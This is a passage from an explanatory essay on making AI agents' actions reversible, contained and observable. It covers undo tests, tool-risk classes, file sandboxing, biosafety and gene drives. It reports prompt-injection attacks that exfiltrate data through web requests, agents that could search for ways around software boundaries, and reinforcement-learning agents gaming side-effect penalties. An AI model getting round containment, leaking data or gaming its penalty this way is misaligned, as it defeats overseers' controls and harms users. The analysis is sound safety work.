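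They applied their tests to 1,871 actions from standard planning benchmarks. For 383 actions they found a guaranteed way to undo the action at a limited cost. For another 506 they found a guaranteed way with no limit on its cost, although all but two of these came from a single benchmark. They showed that 158 actions were irreversible. The tests could not classify 813, or 43%, even though the planner in these artificial worlds knows every fact and every possible effect.

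Deciding whether an action can be reversed is hard in general. *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility* (Med, Morak and colleagues, 2025) proved that deciding weak reversibility is PSPACE-complete, about as hard as finding an ordinary plan. Deciding strong reversibility is EXPTIME-complete, so the time any general method needs grows exponentially in the worst cases. *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2026) extended the question to whole types of action, such as loading any package into any truck. No program can always find the answer to the most general form of that problem. But if the same steps must reverse the action wherever it occurs, as unloading reverses loading, the problem is no harder for the whole type than for a single action.

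### How much an action puts out of reach

Some irreversible actions lose more than others. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) tried to measure this loss in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, for reinforcement learning agents, which learn from numerical rewards. They wanted an agent carrying a box across a room to avoid breaking vases on the way, even if nobody had listed vases in advance as things to protect.

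They start from the reachability of one state from another:

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps from x to y, the maximum is over all the agent's possible strategies, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γ = 1, then R is simply the highest probability with which the agent can ever get from x to y. One obvious penalty is 1 − R(s; s′), where s is the current state and s′ is a baseline state for comparison. But this penalty reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent can't get back to the baseline, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the other ninety-nine.

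Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability over all states x in the set of states S:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

The agent's reward at each step is then its ordinary reward minus β times d, where β sets the weight of the penalty. The agent may still do something irreversible if the reward is high enough. Krakovna and colleagues wanted this because some tasks require irreversible actions, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette.

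A corridor of four squares is enough to work through the formula. The agent stands on square 1 and a box stands on square 2. The agent can walk, and it can push the box to the right, but it can't pull the box or get past it. There are six possible states, which we can write as the agent's square followed by the box's: 1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 1–4, 2–4 and 3–4. At the start, the agent can reach all six. After one push, it is in state 2–3 and can never return to 1–2. After two pushes, it is in state 3–4, and the box is stuck at the end. With γ = 1 and the starting state as the baseline, the two penalties are:

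| Agent's action | States still reachable | 1 − R | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 0 | 0 |
| One push | 5 of 6 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Two pushes | 3 of 6 | 1 | 1/2 |

Only relative reachability gives the agent a reason to stop after one push. If γ is below 1, the agent is also penalized for making other states take longer to reach. With γ = 0.9, an agent in state 2–3 that steps back to square 1 can undo the step in one move, but it is still penalized by about 0.06 compared with staying put, because most of the other states are now one step farther away.

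Krakovna and colleagues tested a similar puzzle in which the agent could push a box into a corner or take a slightly longer route and push it aside. Agents with the simple penalty pushed the box into the corner, while agents with relative reachability took the longer route.

The choice of baseline mattered just as much. In one test, a dish of sushi moved along a conveyor belt toward a hungry customer. Eating is irreversible, so agents that used relative reachability with the starting state as the baseline took the dish off the belt to keep the customer from eating it. Krakovna and colleagues then changed the baseline to the state that would have existed if the agent had never acted. In another test, this led some agents to rescue a vase from a belt, collect the reward, and put the vase back so that it would break as it would have without them. Both problems disappeared when the researchers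 compared each action with doing nothing at that step and allowed for delayed effects.

Relative reachability is mostly of historical interest as a practical tool. The exact version requires the agent to compare every pair of states, which is impossible outside small grids. *Avoiding side effects in complex environments* (2020) points out that the work grows with the square of the number of states. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), a follow-up by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, instead rewarded the agent for remaining able to complete possible future tasks. The original formula also gives every state equal weight, so losing the only state in which a patient is alive could count for as little as losing one position of a box. Krakovna and colleagues suggested learning better weights from people.

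The sushi test still points to a flaw in the planning definition. The definition, π[a[s]] = s, requires a return to the earlier state, but other people keep changing the world after the agent acts. If the electrolyte group restores last night's backup, it erases both the agent's error and everything the group's members entered today. The group wants the database as it would be if the agent had never touched it. This is the same as the earlier state when nobody else has made changes.

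### Compensation and revocation

People often make up for an action's effect in some other way instead of restoring what was there before, which database engineers call compensation. A database transaction normally takes effect completely or not at all, and a long one can keep other users waiting, as GoEx's held-open changes could. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones so that other users can work in between. The database guarantees that it will either finish the whole sequence or run compensating transactions to amend the completed part.

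Suppose an agent books a flight and a hotel for a conference, finds that the conference is full, and cancels both bookings. The airline may keep a fee, so the traveler may not get all their money back. Other people could also see each booking as soon as the agent made it. If someone found the flight full and took the train instead, the cancellation does not help them.

Compensation therefore fails the test π[a[s]] = s. It leads to a different state that somebody accepts as good enough, which raises the question of who has to accept it. Some recent tools for AI agents treat compensation as a middle category. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), for example, scores it below an exact inverse but above an irreversible effect.

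Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, distinguishes revoking a decision from reversing its consequences. A government that has opened a redwood forest to logging can revoke the permit in an afternoon, but the felled trees would take centuries to replace. Some irrevocable decisions have reversible consequences. For example, a customer may be unable to recall a bank transfer, but the recipient can send the money back. Switching off an AI agent revokes its permission to act but doesn't undo what it has already done.

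### Five classes for an agent's tools

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) turn these distinctions into a practical scheme for AI agents by assigning each tool to one of five classes. They also compiled a registry of 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to tools.

| Class | Condition | Suggested policy | Tools in the registry |
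|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act freely | 333 (62.1%) |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify | 31 (5.8%) |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | 18 (3.4%) |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 (7.3%) |
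| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act autonomously | 115 (21.5%) |

Exact restoration, which R1 requires, has three conditions:

- Someone has recorded the earlier state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
- Whoever took the action can already write that state back without another person's help.
- No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

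The first condition applies to the overwritten measurement, because the group needed to know the old value to restore it. The second depends on who is acting. If only an administrator can restore a backup, the change is R1 for the administrator but not for the agent. The third makes many ordinary actions irreversible, because restoring a backup doesn't make people forget what they have read. An audit log with a complete record of the earlier state may meet only the first condition.

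The class depends on both the tool and what the agent asks it to do. A database tool may get a lower class for a simple query than for a deletion. If a call has several effects, the most serious one determines its class. An unclassified tool counts as R4. A group can lower a class by saving a copy first, but the software must confirm that the copy exists before the call goes ahead. Waghmare and Sufi assume that each call does what the agent requested, so the classes don't cover tools that malfunction.

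More than half of the tools that change anything (115 of 203) are R4. This is weak evidence of how often agents take irreversible actions, because the registry counts each tool once, however often agents use it. The labels are also drafts that Waghmare and Sufi produced with the help of AI.

MCP already lets developers mark a tool as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi translated these marks into their classes and compared them with the registry for 481 tools, finding differences for 118. If an agent must ask a person before using any tool classed R2 or higher, relying on the marks alone would let through 20 tools that the registry would stop and stop 41 that the registry would let through. One reason for these mismatches is that the marks can't indicate that an action is compensable. The comparison can't settle which label is right in any given case.

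### One reviewer and 148 ratings

To check the labels, Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated the 148 that had enough documentation. The ratings matched the registry for 75 tools, or 51%. Sufi chose a higher class for 67 and a lower one for six.

This does not measure accuracy, because Sufi is a coauthor of the paper and reviewed 139 of the 148 ratings by approving an AI's proposals in batches. Since AI also helped draft the registry, the two sets of labels could share the same mistakes. At least one of the AI's proposals was wrong, rating a browser search tool as having no effect because it missed an option that writes the results to a file. Waghmare and Sufi originally planned to compare three people's ratings, and they acknowledge that this review cannot replace such a study.

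The 51% figure also depends on the sample, which included every R1 and R2 tool but only about a tenth of the R0 tools, the easiest to classify. If the match rate for each class held across the whole registry, the overall rate would be about 74%. Both rates measure agreement between two AI-assisted sets of labels, not whether either set is correct.

Sufi's ratings matched the labels of 28 of the 34 R0 tools in the sample and 30 of the 34 R4 tools, but only one of the 31 R1 tools. Sufi put 15 of the other R1 tools in R2, ten in R3 and five in R4. Some of these differences came from assumptions about whether an outsider might see the change, or who could carry out the recovery. So much disagreement in even a friendly review is worrying, because R1 is the class that would let an agent change things without asking first.

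### Testing whether undo works

Waghmare and Sufi also tried to undo some actions and checked the results. They used small artificial files and databases and picked cases that seemed likely to be revealing, so the results show ways recovery can fail but not how often it does.

In the file tests, an agent edited a document and, in some cases, a colleague edited it afterward. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file brought back the original exactly, but it also erased the colleague's work in all eight tests where a colleague had made edits. A more cautious rule, which restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit, preserved the colleague's work but left the agent's mistake in place.

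The third method was a three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current version to work out who changed what. When the colleague had edited a different paragraph, the merge removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's in all four tests. When both had edited the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged, so the colleague's work was safe, but a person would have had to resolve the conflict.

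Git, the version-control program, has a standard command to undo a commit, which is a saved set of changes. It worked in the simple case, but when Git was in the middle of a merge of two lines of work, the command restored the files and lost the information that a merge was under way. The registry had labeled the commit tool R1 without mentioning this exception. The result was even worse when a colleague had committed after the agent, because the command removed the colleague's commit, the latest one, and kept the agent's.

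The database tests had similar results. An agent created a table, a colleague added a row to it, and deleting the table then returned the database to its starting state. By the planning definition, this was a perfect reversal, even though it deleted the colleague's row. A safer way to undo changes to existing data was to save the old value and restore it only if the agent's value was still there.

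The outcome can also depend on details that neither the agent nor its user is likely to know. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web forms, closed the tab and tried to get the text back. Reopening the tab recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three browsers. A single reversibility class for "close tab" will therefore be wrong for some users.

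In all of these tests, changes happened one at a time. Waghmare and Sufi did not test what happens when a colleague saves a file while someone is restoring it, or when the system crashes partway through.

### Disclosure

Disclosing information is harder to undo than most data loss. A lost file may turn up on another computer, but no sequence of actions reliably makes a person forget what they have learned. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, and neither a backup nor the ability to delete the message later lowers that class.

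People can sometimes make a disclosure harmless without undoing it. If an agent leaks a password, the account holder can change it, which makes the leaked one useless. No similar fix exists for a leaked medical record or trade secret. R4 also covers disclosures that do no harm, such as an email confirming the time of a meeting. An agent that needed approval for every such email would be tiresome to use, so severity needs a separate assessment, as Waghmare and Sufi agree.

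Notifications are less clear to classify. If an agent edits a record and the software automatically notifies ten people, Waghmare and Sufi classify the action by whether the agent can restore the record. They admit that a reviewer who counts every notification as a disclosure would choose a higher class. Their rule keeps many everyday edits out of R4, but it fits poorly with their third condition if some of the ten people are outsiders.

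Disclosure also explains the most striking number in the paper. Waghmare and Sufi took 2,158 recorded runs of an AI agent, all running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and worked out when different rules would have made the agent stop and ask a person. In 949 of the runs, someone had planted malicious instructions in the data that the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 of these, and Waghmare and Sufi could identify the action responsible in 29 of the 47.

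A simple rule that requires approval before any action that changes something would have stopped 18 of the 29, and the paper's own rule would have stopped all of them. The paper's rule treats any call that could send data out as R4 once the agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list. In 1,209 harmless runs, it would have required approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simple rule.

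Waghmare and Sufi's rule stopped the 11 additional attacks only because it treats fetching a web page as a possible disclosure. This is reasonable, because an agent can put private data in the address it requests, and whoever runs the site will receive it. When they counted fetching web pages as ordinary reading, their rule stopped 18 attacks, the same number as the simple rule. The result is therefore better evidence for watching web requests than for the five classes. All 11 attacks also came from a single simulated workplace, and nobody knows whether a person would have refused the requests.

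The replay suggests that this kind of classification is unlikely to give agents much more freedom soon. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent succeeded, only 119 would have finished without an interruption, compared with 118 under the simple rule. Saving copies of files first would have removed one of the 1,904 requests. Much of these agents' work was customer service for airlines, shops and phone companies, so a research agent that mostly edits its own files might benefit more.

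### Hard cases

Suppose an agent deletes a message that someone has already read. If the planner's model includes only the contents of the chat channel, deleting the message restores the earlier state. If the model also includes what the reader knows, no action can restore it. The formal definition doesn't specify which facts belong in the model, so the people applying it have to decide. When they are judging how much freedom an agent should have, the reader's knowledge belongs in the model, because most of the harm from a bad message comes from people reading it. The agent could have undone the message only before someone read it, and that may have been a matter of seconds. After that, an apology or correction can only compensate for the harm.

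**A refunded payment.** A refund is usually compensation too, even if the amount is exact, because the customer was without the money for a while. Under Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, a refund can make the payment R2 if its cost has a known limit and the remaining difference is acceptable to the principal, the party whose ability to recover they assess. The principal may be the company that made the mistake. It would be better to ask the customer, who may not think that $50 next week makes up for a bounced rent check today. If the money went to a fraudster who has disappeared, no refund is available and the payment may be R4.

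**Published model weights.** A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Publishing them is clearly R4, because the company can revoke its decision by taking the files down but can't delete other people's copies. If the download records show that nobody has taken a copy yet, removal does reverse the release, but for a popular model this is likely to be true for minutes at most. A company can fix a flaw in a model that runs only on its own servers, but releasing an improved version of published weights doesn't change the copies of the old one.

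**An injury that heals.** A laboratory robot bruises a technician's hand, and within two weeks the tissue returns to its earlier state without anyone doing anything. With γ = 1, relative reachability would give no penalty if the technician could eventually do everything they could do before. But definitions that compare only the states before and after miss any harm in between, such as the technician's two weeks of pain. As with the wrongly frozen bank account, that harm belongs in the recovery cost C. C may therefore be high even at r = 1, and few people would want to let a robot cause such an injury merely because it heals.

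**The research agent's four tool calls.** The classes give a rough ranking of the electrolyte agent's options, although each depends on the circumstances.

| Tool call | Likely class | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Run a simulation | R0 | The simulation can send data outside the sandbox |
| Edit the shared database | R1 | Nobody saved the old values, or someone has already used the new ones |
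| Email the collaborator | R4 | The mail system holds messages for a while before sending them |
| Start a synthesis | R3 | The reaction could injure someone or destroy a sample that nobody can replace |

The simulation counts as having no effect only if the group ignores the computing time it uses. The database edit is the most likely to change class without anyone noticing, because it stops being R1 once an outside party acts on the new values. Whether a colleague in the same group is an "outside party" is open to interpretation.

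Waghmare and Sufi put all changes to the physical world in R3. This seems too strict for a routine synthesis, which sounds more like R2 because the group can buy more reagents and clean the equipment at a predictable cost. It may be too lenient for a reaction that nobody has run before. The group can still replace the reagents, but it can't put a limit on the cost of dealing with the product until it has some idea what the product is.

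## Containing effects in software, simulation and laboratories

The electrolyte group can contain the effects of an unfamiliar reaction before it knows what the reaction will make. It does this by letting the agent mix only a few milliliters inside a sealed cabinet.

Containment requires less knowledge of a system's behavior than reversibility or observability does. To judge whether an action is reversible, someone has to know what it changes. To notice its effects, someone has to know roughly what to look for. To contain it, people mainly need to know the ways in which effects can get out. For each way out i, let kᵢ be the most that can pass through it and hᵢ the worst harm that one unit of it can do. If the harms simply add up, the harm outside the boundary is at most

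H ≤ k₁h₁ + k₂h₂ + … + kₙhₙ.

This sum does not depend on which action the system takes or how likely that action is, but people still need to know how much harm each permitted action could do. A spending cap works because people know that wasting a dollar loses only that dollar. A limit on the number of emails does little to limit harm, because an agent allowed one email a day could reveal a trade secret worth millions in the first one. The sum also omits any harm that could occur through a way out the group has overlooked.

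### What to limit

People can limit an agent's effects in at least five ways, each of which leaves some harm possible.

| What people limit | Example for the electrolyte agent | Harm that is still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The agent can read battery measurements but not patent drafts | It misinterprets or leaks the measurements |
| Network access | It can contact one chemical supplier and nobody else | It sends the supplier confidential results |
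| Money and computing | It can spend $30 per run | It reaches a false conclusion cheaply |
| Physical reach | The robot handles small volumes in a sealed cabinet | It ruins the equipment in the cabinet |
| Self-spreading | Nothing that can copy itself may leave the laboratory | It contaminates other samples in the laboratory |

Even with a $30 limit on each run, a thousand runs can cost $30,000, so the group also needs a cap on total spending across all runs and all copies of the agent.

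Self-spreading effects need separate treatment because they keep growing after they escape. A single virus particle or computer worm that doubles 20 times becomes about a million. Limiting the initial quantity therefore achieves little, and people have to prevent copying or keep every copy inside. Published information can spread similarly if readers pass it on.

### Holding file changes in a temporary layer

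Complete isolation is the simplest way to contain software. An agent working in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files, can't damage the user's real files, but its useful changes stay in the virtual machine too. *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try* (Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise developed at Brown University and three other universities. Their Linux program, try, lets a command work on what look like the user's real files, but holds back its changes until someone accepts them.

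The user types "try" in front of the command, and the program then goes through four steps:

1. It creates an empty temporary layer and places it over the real files. When the command opens a file, it gets the version in the temporary layer if there is one and the real version otherwise. The user can also hide chosen files from the command.
2. It runs the command, along with any other programs that the command starts. If the command changes a file, the new version goes into the temporary layer. If it deletes a file, a marker in the layer hides the file from the command, but the real file stays where it was.
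3. It lists everything the command has added, changed or deleted.
4. It lets the user apply all of the changes, apply some of them, discard them or store them for later. Only when the user applies a change does it reach the real files.

In one of the paper's examples, someone asks a language model for a script that cleans up the folder it is in. Because of a mistake, the script deletes every file the user is allowed to change when it is run from certain locations. Under try, the user sees a list of deletions, starting with the folders that contain everyone's personal files and the system's settings, and can discard all the changes.

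The user can also store one command's changes and run the next command on top of them. An agent could therefore edit a program, compile it and run its tests before anyone accepts the edit.

Lamprou and colleagues tested try on 25 tasks in five groups. In every task it captured the relevant changes to files, and applying those changes gave the same result as running the command directly. It was also faster than Docker, a popular tool for isolating programs, in all 25 tasks, partly because Docker had to copy files in and out. The slowdown compared with running without isolation varied a great deal:

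| Five tasks in each group | Running time with try, as a multiple of the time without it |
|---|---|
| Scripts written by ChatGPT | 1.1 to 1.9 |
| Programs with several dependent steps | 1.0 to 1.7 |
| Software projects with harmful hidden scripts | 1.0 to 1.3 |
| Previews of what a command would do | 4.9 to 82.6 |
| Detailed tracing of standard utilities | 1.7 to 8.3 |

Some commands have a built-in preview mode, which took 0.03 seconds on average, while previewing with try took 0.26 seconds. This comparison makes try's previews look much worse than they are, because the built-in modes do almost no work, whereas try runs the command and the user then discards the result. Running the command can also give a more complete preview. The built-in preview of rsync, a file-copying program, omitted some changes that try reported.

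These results are good evidence that the method works with ordinary software, but much weaker evidence of containment. Lamprou and colleagues designed try for accidents and everyday mistakes, and they explicitly exclude malicious programs that know about try and attempt to get around it. For an agent that might do this, try is better understood as a way to keep file changes reversible until someone applies them. Containing such an agent would require a stronger boundary.

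The method also depends on the reviewer. People who used `try` often discarded changes when a command had written files in an unexpected place or had changed more files than they expected. Both signs are easy to spot without understanding the files. A harmful edit to the one file the agent was supposed to change is harder to catch. An add-on uses a language model to summarize lists of changes that are too long to read, but the user must then rely on a second unpredictable system to include the change that matters.

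Long delays before review could also cause problems. When the user accepts a changed file, `try` replaces the real file with the new version. This could erase any edits a colleague has made to the real file in the meantime, as happened when Waghmare and Sufi restored whole files from saved copies.

### Messages and leaks

try can switch off a command's access to the network, but it can't hold back a message and show it to the user first. If the network is on and an agent sends an email, discarding the agent's file changes does not recall the email. Lamprou and colleagues report that students used try with agents that read web pages and connected to email and messaging services. It still protected the students' files when an agent acted on misleading information from the web, but it did not control what the agent sent.

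Holding messages in an outbox for review would help with some of this, and works best when the agent doesn't need a reply. If the agent needs a collaborator's answer, it has to wait or do something else while the question is held, because a computer can't work out that answer the way it can work out what an edited file would contain and show it to the agent in the temporary layer.

Actions that each seem harmless can also disclose private information when combined. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, describe a user who asks an agent to set up a new project by copying a settings file from an old one, and then to publish the project on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The settings file contains a private key. The researchers observed Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, leak a key this way. Blocking the network would have prevented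 the leak, but the researchers expect that users, who often want to publish things, would quickly switch off such a blunt restriction.

Their alternative is to put a small sandbox around each operation in a tool that affects the outside world, such as writing a file or contacting a server. A separate program analyzes the tool's code, lists the effects it could have and checks that the developer has protected every such operation. Before each call, software on the user's side compares the list with the user's policy and either blocks the call or sends limits with it, such as allowing the tool to write only to the project's folder. In an early trial on a real tool server, the analysis found unprotected effects.

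This is less restrictive than cutting off the network, but it requires more knowledge. Someone has to write a policy that fits the situation, and the user needs proof that the server is running the same code that the program analyzed.

### How reliable a boundary has to be

A cap is useful only if it holds. Suppose that an action is certain to go wrong and nobody can undo it. If the boundary limits the harm to K but fails with probability q, the expected loss is

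(1 − q)K + qH,

where H is now the harm if the boundary fails. Take a cap of 100 and a boundary that fails once in 100 times. If H is 10,000, the expected loss is 199, about twice what it would be with a perfect boundary. If H is a billion, the expected loss is about 10 million. To bring the part due to boundary failure down to 100, the boundary could fail only once in 10 million times.

Nobody could show such a low failure rate by testing alone, because by the earlier rule it would take about 30 million trials without a failure. Using several boundaries can help. If two boundaries each fail once in 100 times and their failures are independent, both will fail at the same time once in 10,000 times. But two sandboxes that rely on the same faulty software may fail together. It is often better to remove a way out entirely, for example by running the agent on a computer with no network connection.

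A failure rate measured in trials is informative if failures happen more or less by chance, but a capable agent that searches for ways around a limit may find a weakness that the trials missed. A boundary that held for last year's model may not hold for this year's. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that boundaries around AI agents failed in several incidents in 2026, including at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

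This weakens the claim that containment doesn't depend on what a system does. The claim is true of a spending cap that a bank enforces and the agent can't alter, but less true of a software boundary on the same computer as the agent, because the agent's actions may affect that boundary.

### What leaves a simulation

Simulation can contain an open-ended system's search. A program like POET can try out millions of strange designs, and the worst of them only crash a simulated robot. But people run simulations to get something out of them, and once a design, program or idea leaves the simulation, they have to contain the effects of using it by some other means. The electrolyte group could use `try` to run a program that its agent has discovered, or make a new solvent in a sealed cabinet, but an idea is harder to contain once somebody has read it.

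Roboticists already face a gap between simulation and the real world. Ecoffet and colleagues call it the "open-ended reality gap" when the simulated agents come from an open-ended search, which makes the gap harder to study. POET keeps generating obstacle courses, so researchers would have to build many of them by hand to test its agents in the real world. Other open-ended systems involve many agents at once, so testing them would take many robots.

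Ecoffet and colleagues propose a cheaper test with two simulations. Agents train in the less accurate one, and the more accurate one stands in for the real world. For POET, researchers could change some of the physical constants or rebuild the courses in a more realistic physics program. They could then see which agents still succeed and whether the others can adapt.

Testing an agent in a second simulation is more informative when the agent fails. If a robot walks well in the first simulation but falls over in the second, it was probably relying on some peculiarity of the first. If it succeeds in both, it may still be relying on a mistake they share. For example, if both of the electrolyte group's simulations treat solvents as perfectly dry, neither can show what happens when a little water gets in. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge that a second simulation doesn't fully represent reality.

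In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) used AI to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Their models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, learned from DNA sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. The researchers used ΦX174, a well-studied virus with 11 genes, as a template. According to *AI Generates Viral Genomes*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, they generated 11,000 candidate genomes and used software to discard those that looked unsuitable. They synthesized 285 of the remaining 302, and only 16 of those produced working viruses.

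About 94% of the synthesized designs failed in the laboratory after passing every check on the computer. The checks covered features such as genome length and likely proteins but didn't simulate a whole infection, so a better simulation might have caught more of the failures. The researchers' prior knowledge could also lead them to expect failure where a design would work. As King (2025) noted when announcing the results, one of the working viruses packaged its DNA in a way that had proved lethal in earlier attempts at deliberate engineering. For safety, an unexpected success is more worrying than a failed design, which costs little more than the price of the DNA.

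### Matching the laboratory to the hazard

Biologists have long used stronger containment for more dangerous organisms. The United States system has four biosafety levels. At level 1, people work at an open bench with microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill. Level 2 is for microbes that cause moderately serious disease, and it adds restricted access and ventilated cabinets for work that might create a spray. Level 3 is for microbes that can cause serious disease when inhaled, such as the bacterium behind tuberculosis, and fans keep air flowing into the laboratory instead of out. At level 4, which is for viruses such as Ebola, people wear full-body suits with their own air supply or handle the virus only inside sealed cabinets.

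Laboratory barriers don't depend on a detailed prediction of what a microbe will do, but someone has to judge how dangerous it is before choosing the right containment level. For a modified organism, laboratories usually start with the hazard of the original organism and then consider what the changes might do. This starting point becomes less useful as designs depart further from known organisms.

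King and colleagues kept the hazard low by choosing a template virus, ΦX174, and a host that biologists already understood. The host, *E. coli* C, is a strain of bacteria that does not cause disease. One of the software checks selected genomes whose proteins were likely to target this strain. The researchers then tested the working viruses on other strains, and King reported no infections outside ΦX174's natural host range.

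Another precaution came before any design work. Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, explains in *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* that Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, and that the model did poorly when tested on proteins from such viruses. This limits what the model can do, but it doesn't contain the effects of what the model does produce, and it depends on nobody adding the missing data later. Gavi therefore points to a second checkpoint, when a digital sequence becomes physical DNA.

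Host specificity is a biological form of containment, since a bacteriophage can't multiply without suitable bacteria. But the bacteria it can infect may change, so a list of them may go out of date. A mixture of the designed viruses quickly overcame two strains of *E. coli* that resist ΦX174, while a similar mixture of natural viruses did not. Overcoming resistance was the purpose of the experiment, because doctors hope to use bacteriophages against bacteria that evolve resistance. A change in hosts matters little for viruses that infect only harmless laboratory bacteria, but the same precautions would be much less reassuring for a virus whose relatives infect people.

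### Automated laboratories

In an automated chemistry or materials laboratory, the equipment's owners can often limit an agent without understanding its plan. They can stock only certain reagents, restrict the volumes the robot can dispense, and keep the reaction in a ventilated enclosure. They can also fit an interlock, a device that stops the equipment when it reaches an unsafe condition. For example, an interlock can cut off the heat above a set temperature, whether the agent made a mistake, misread a sensor or had a good reason for raising the heat. This works only if the agent cannot change the temperature limit.

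Software checks can add to these physical limits. ChemCrow, a 2023 chemistry agent that ran some of its syntheses on a remote robotic platform, checked requested molecules against lists of controlled chemicals and explosives. Such lists are useful for known dangers but can't include a compound that nobody has made before, while a limit of five milliliters still applies to it.

Five milliliters of a very toxic substance could still injure someone, so the volume limit caps the harm only if the group can also put some limit on the toxicity. Until then, the group might keep the product in the enclosure and let only measurements out. This would be tedious for a routine electrolyte but sensible for a product that nobody recognizes, and the group could relax the rule as it learned more.

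### Gene drives

A gene drive is a genetic change designed to spread through a wild population, for example to reduce the number of mosquitoes that carry malaria. An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to about half its offspring. A gene drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so nearly all offspring inherit it. It can spread even if it makes the animals less healthy or less fertile.

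A simple model shows how little the size of a release matters. Let u be the share of gene copies in the population that don't carry the drive. Assume that animals mate at random, that the drive always copies itself and that it does no harm to its carriers. An offspring then passes on a normal copy only if it inherited one from both parents, so in each generation u becomes u². If the drive starts in 1% of the gene copies, its share after n generations is

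1 − 0.99^(2ⁿ).

An ideal gene drive that starts at 1% would reach about 28% after five generations, 72% after seven and more than 99% after nine. An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would stay at around 1%. Real drives can spread less effectively, because some animals develop resistance and because the drive can harm its carriers. But in 2018, researchers at Imperial College London reported that a drive had spread to every mosquito in their caged populations within 7 to 11 generations, after which the populations collapsed.

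Researchers can contain a gene drive in the laboratory by keeping the animals in cages and sealed rooms, working where escaped animals would not survive, or splitting the drive into parts that can't spread together. Releasing a drive of this kind into the wild ends containment, because the drive is meant to spread. Biologists have proposed a second drive to overwrite an unwanted first one, but that would leave another engineered gene in the population, so at best it would compensate for the first release rather than reverse it. They have also proposed drives that run out after a limited number of generations, which would restore some limit on the spread.

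Gene drives are a useful test of the proposal because they can be fairly predictable. A standard based on predictability might allow biologists to release a drive once they could model its spread well. The proposal would still require a great deal of evidence, because no one could contain the drive or count on reversing it.

### Models that stay inside the company

Some AI companies now have to decide whether to keep their strongest models for their own use. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models that were difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some people want to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others want the companies to stop training new ones.

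An Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility begins during training and includes how it uses its own models. It also said it had delayed the training of a recent model to allow more security work. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Anthropic's statement is correct if safety means containment. Internal use limits who can give the model instructions, and it avoids the irreversible step of publishing the model's weights. It doesn't by itself limit the data, network access or money available to the model, and a company may give a model more access to its own systems than any customer would. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports, for instance, that Anthropic uses its unreleased Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agentic work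 and generating data.

Still, the statement doesn't show that release would be just as safe. A released model has far more users, some of whom will try to misuse it, and each new user is another way for harm to get out. Mills's sources are anonymous, and their accounts don't include how often a boundary failed or how much harm resulted. But their accounts are a reason to limit a model as soon as it can act, even if the company never intends to sell it.

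The products of an internal model can also leave the company, much as a design leaves a simulation. Mills says that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Other mathematicians can check that proof without access to the model. A flaw in code or training data produced by an internal model may be much harder to find. If a company trains its next public model on that data, the flaw could reach customers who never used the internal one.

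## Noticing harm while it can still be corrected

Even an easily fixed flaw is a problem if nobody finds it. The electrolyte group can restore an overwritten measurement from a backup, but only if somebody realizes that the new value is wrong. Observability means that someone who can respond will reliably notice the effects before the recovery window closes. A complete log of an agent's actions helps only if somebody reads it in time, understands what went wrong and can fix it.

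Some recovery windows close on a known date, such as the day a company deletes an old backup. Others close at a time the group can't know in advance, such as when somebody opens an email or orders chemicals based on a wrong measurement.

### Backups that expire

Let d be the time until someone notices an error, f the time it then takes to fix it, and w the length of the recovery window. An effect is reversible in practice only if

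d + f < w.

The chance of recovery, r, is therefore the chance that this inequality holds, multiplied by the chance that the fix works if someone tries it in time.

Suppose the group's software backs up the database every night and deletes each backup after 30 days. On day 0, the agent replaces 40 measurements it considers outliers with averages. Nothing crashes, and the new values look more plausible than the old ones. On day 45, a student repeats one of the experiments and notices the discrepancy. The backups all work, but the oldest one left is from day 15 and already contains the averages, so the group can't use them to restore the original measurements.

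The group could have kept its backups longer or looked for errors sooner. The table assumes that people come across an error by chance, with the same probability each day, and need two days to fix it.

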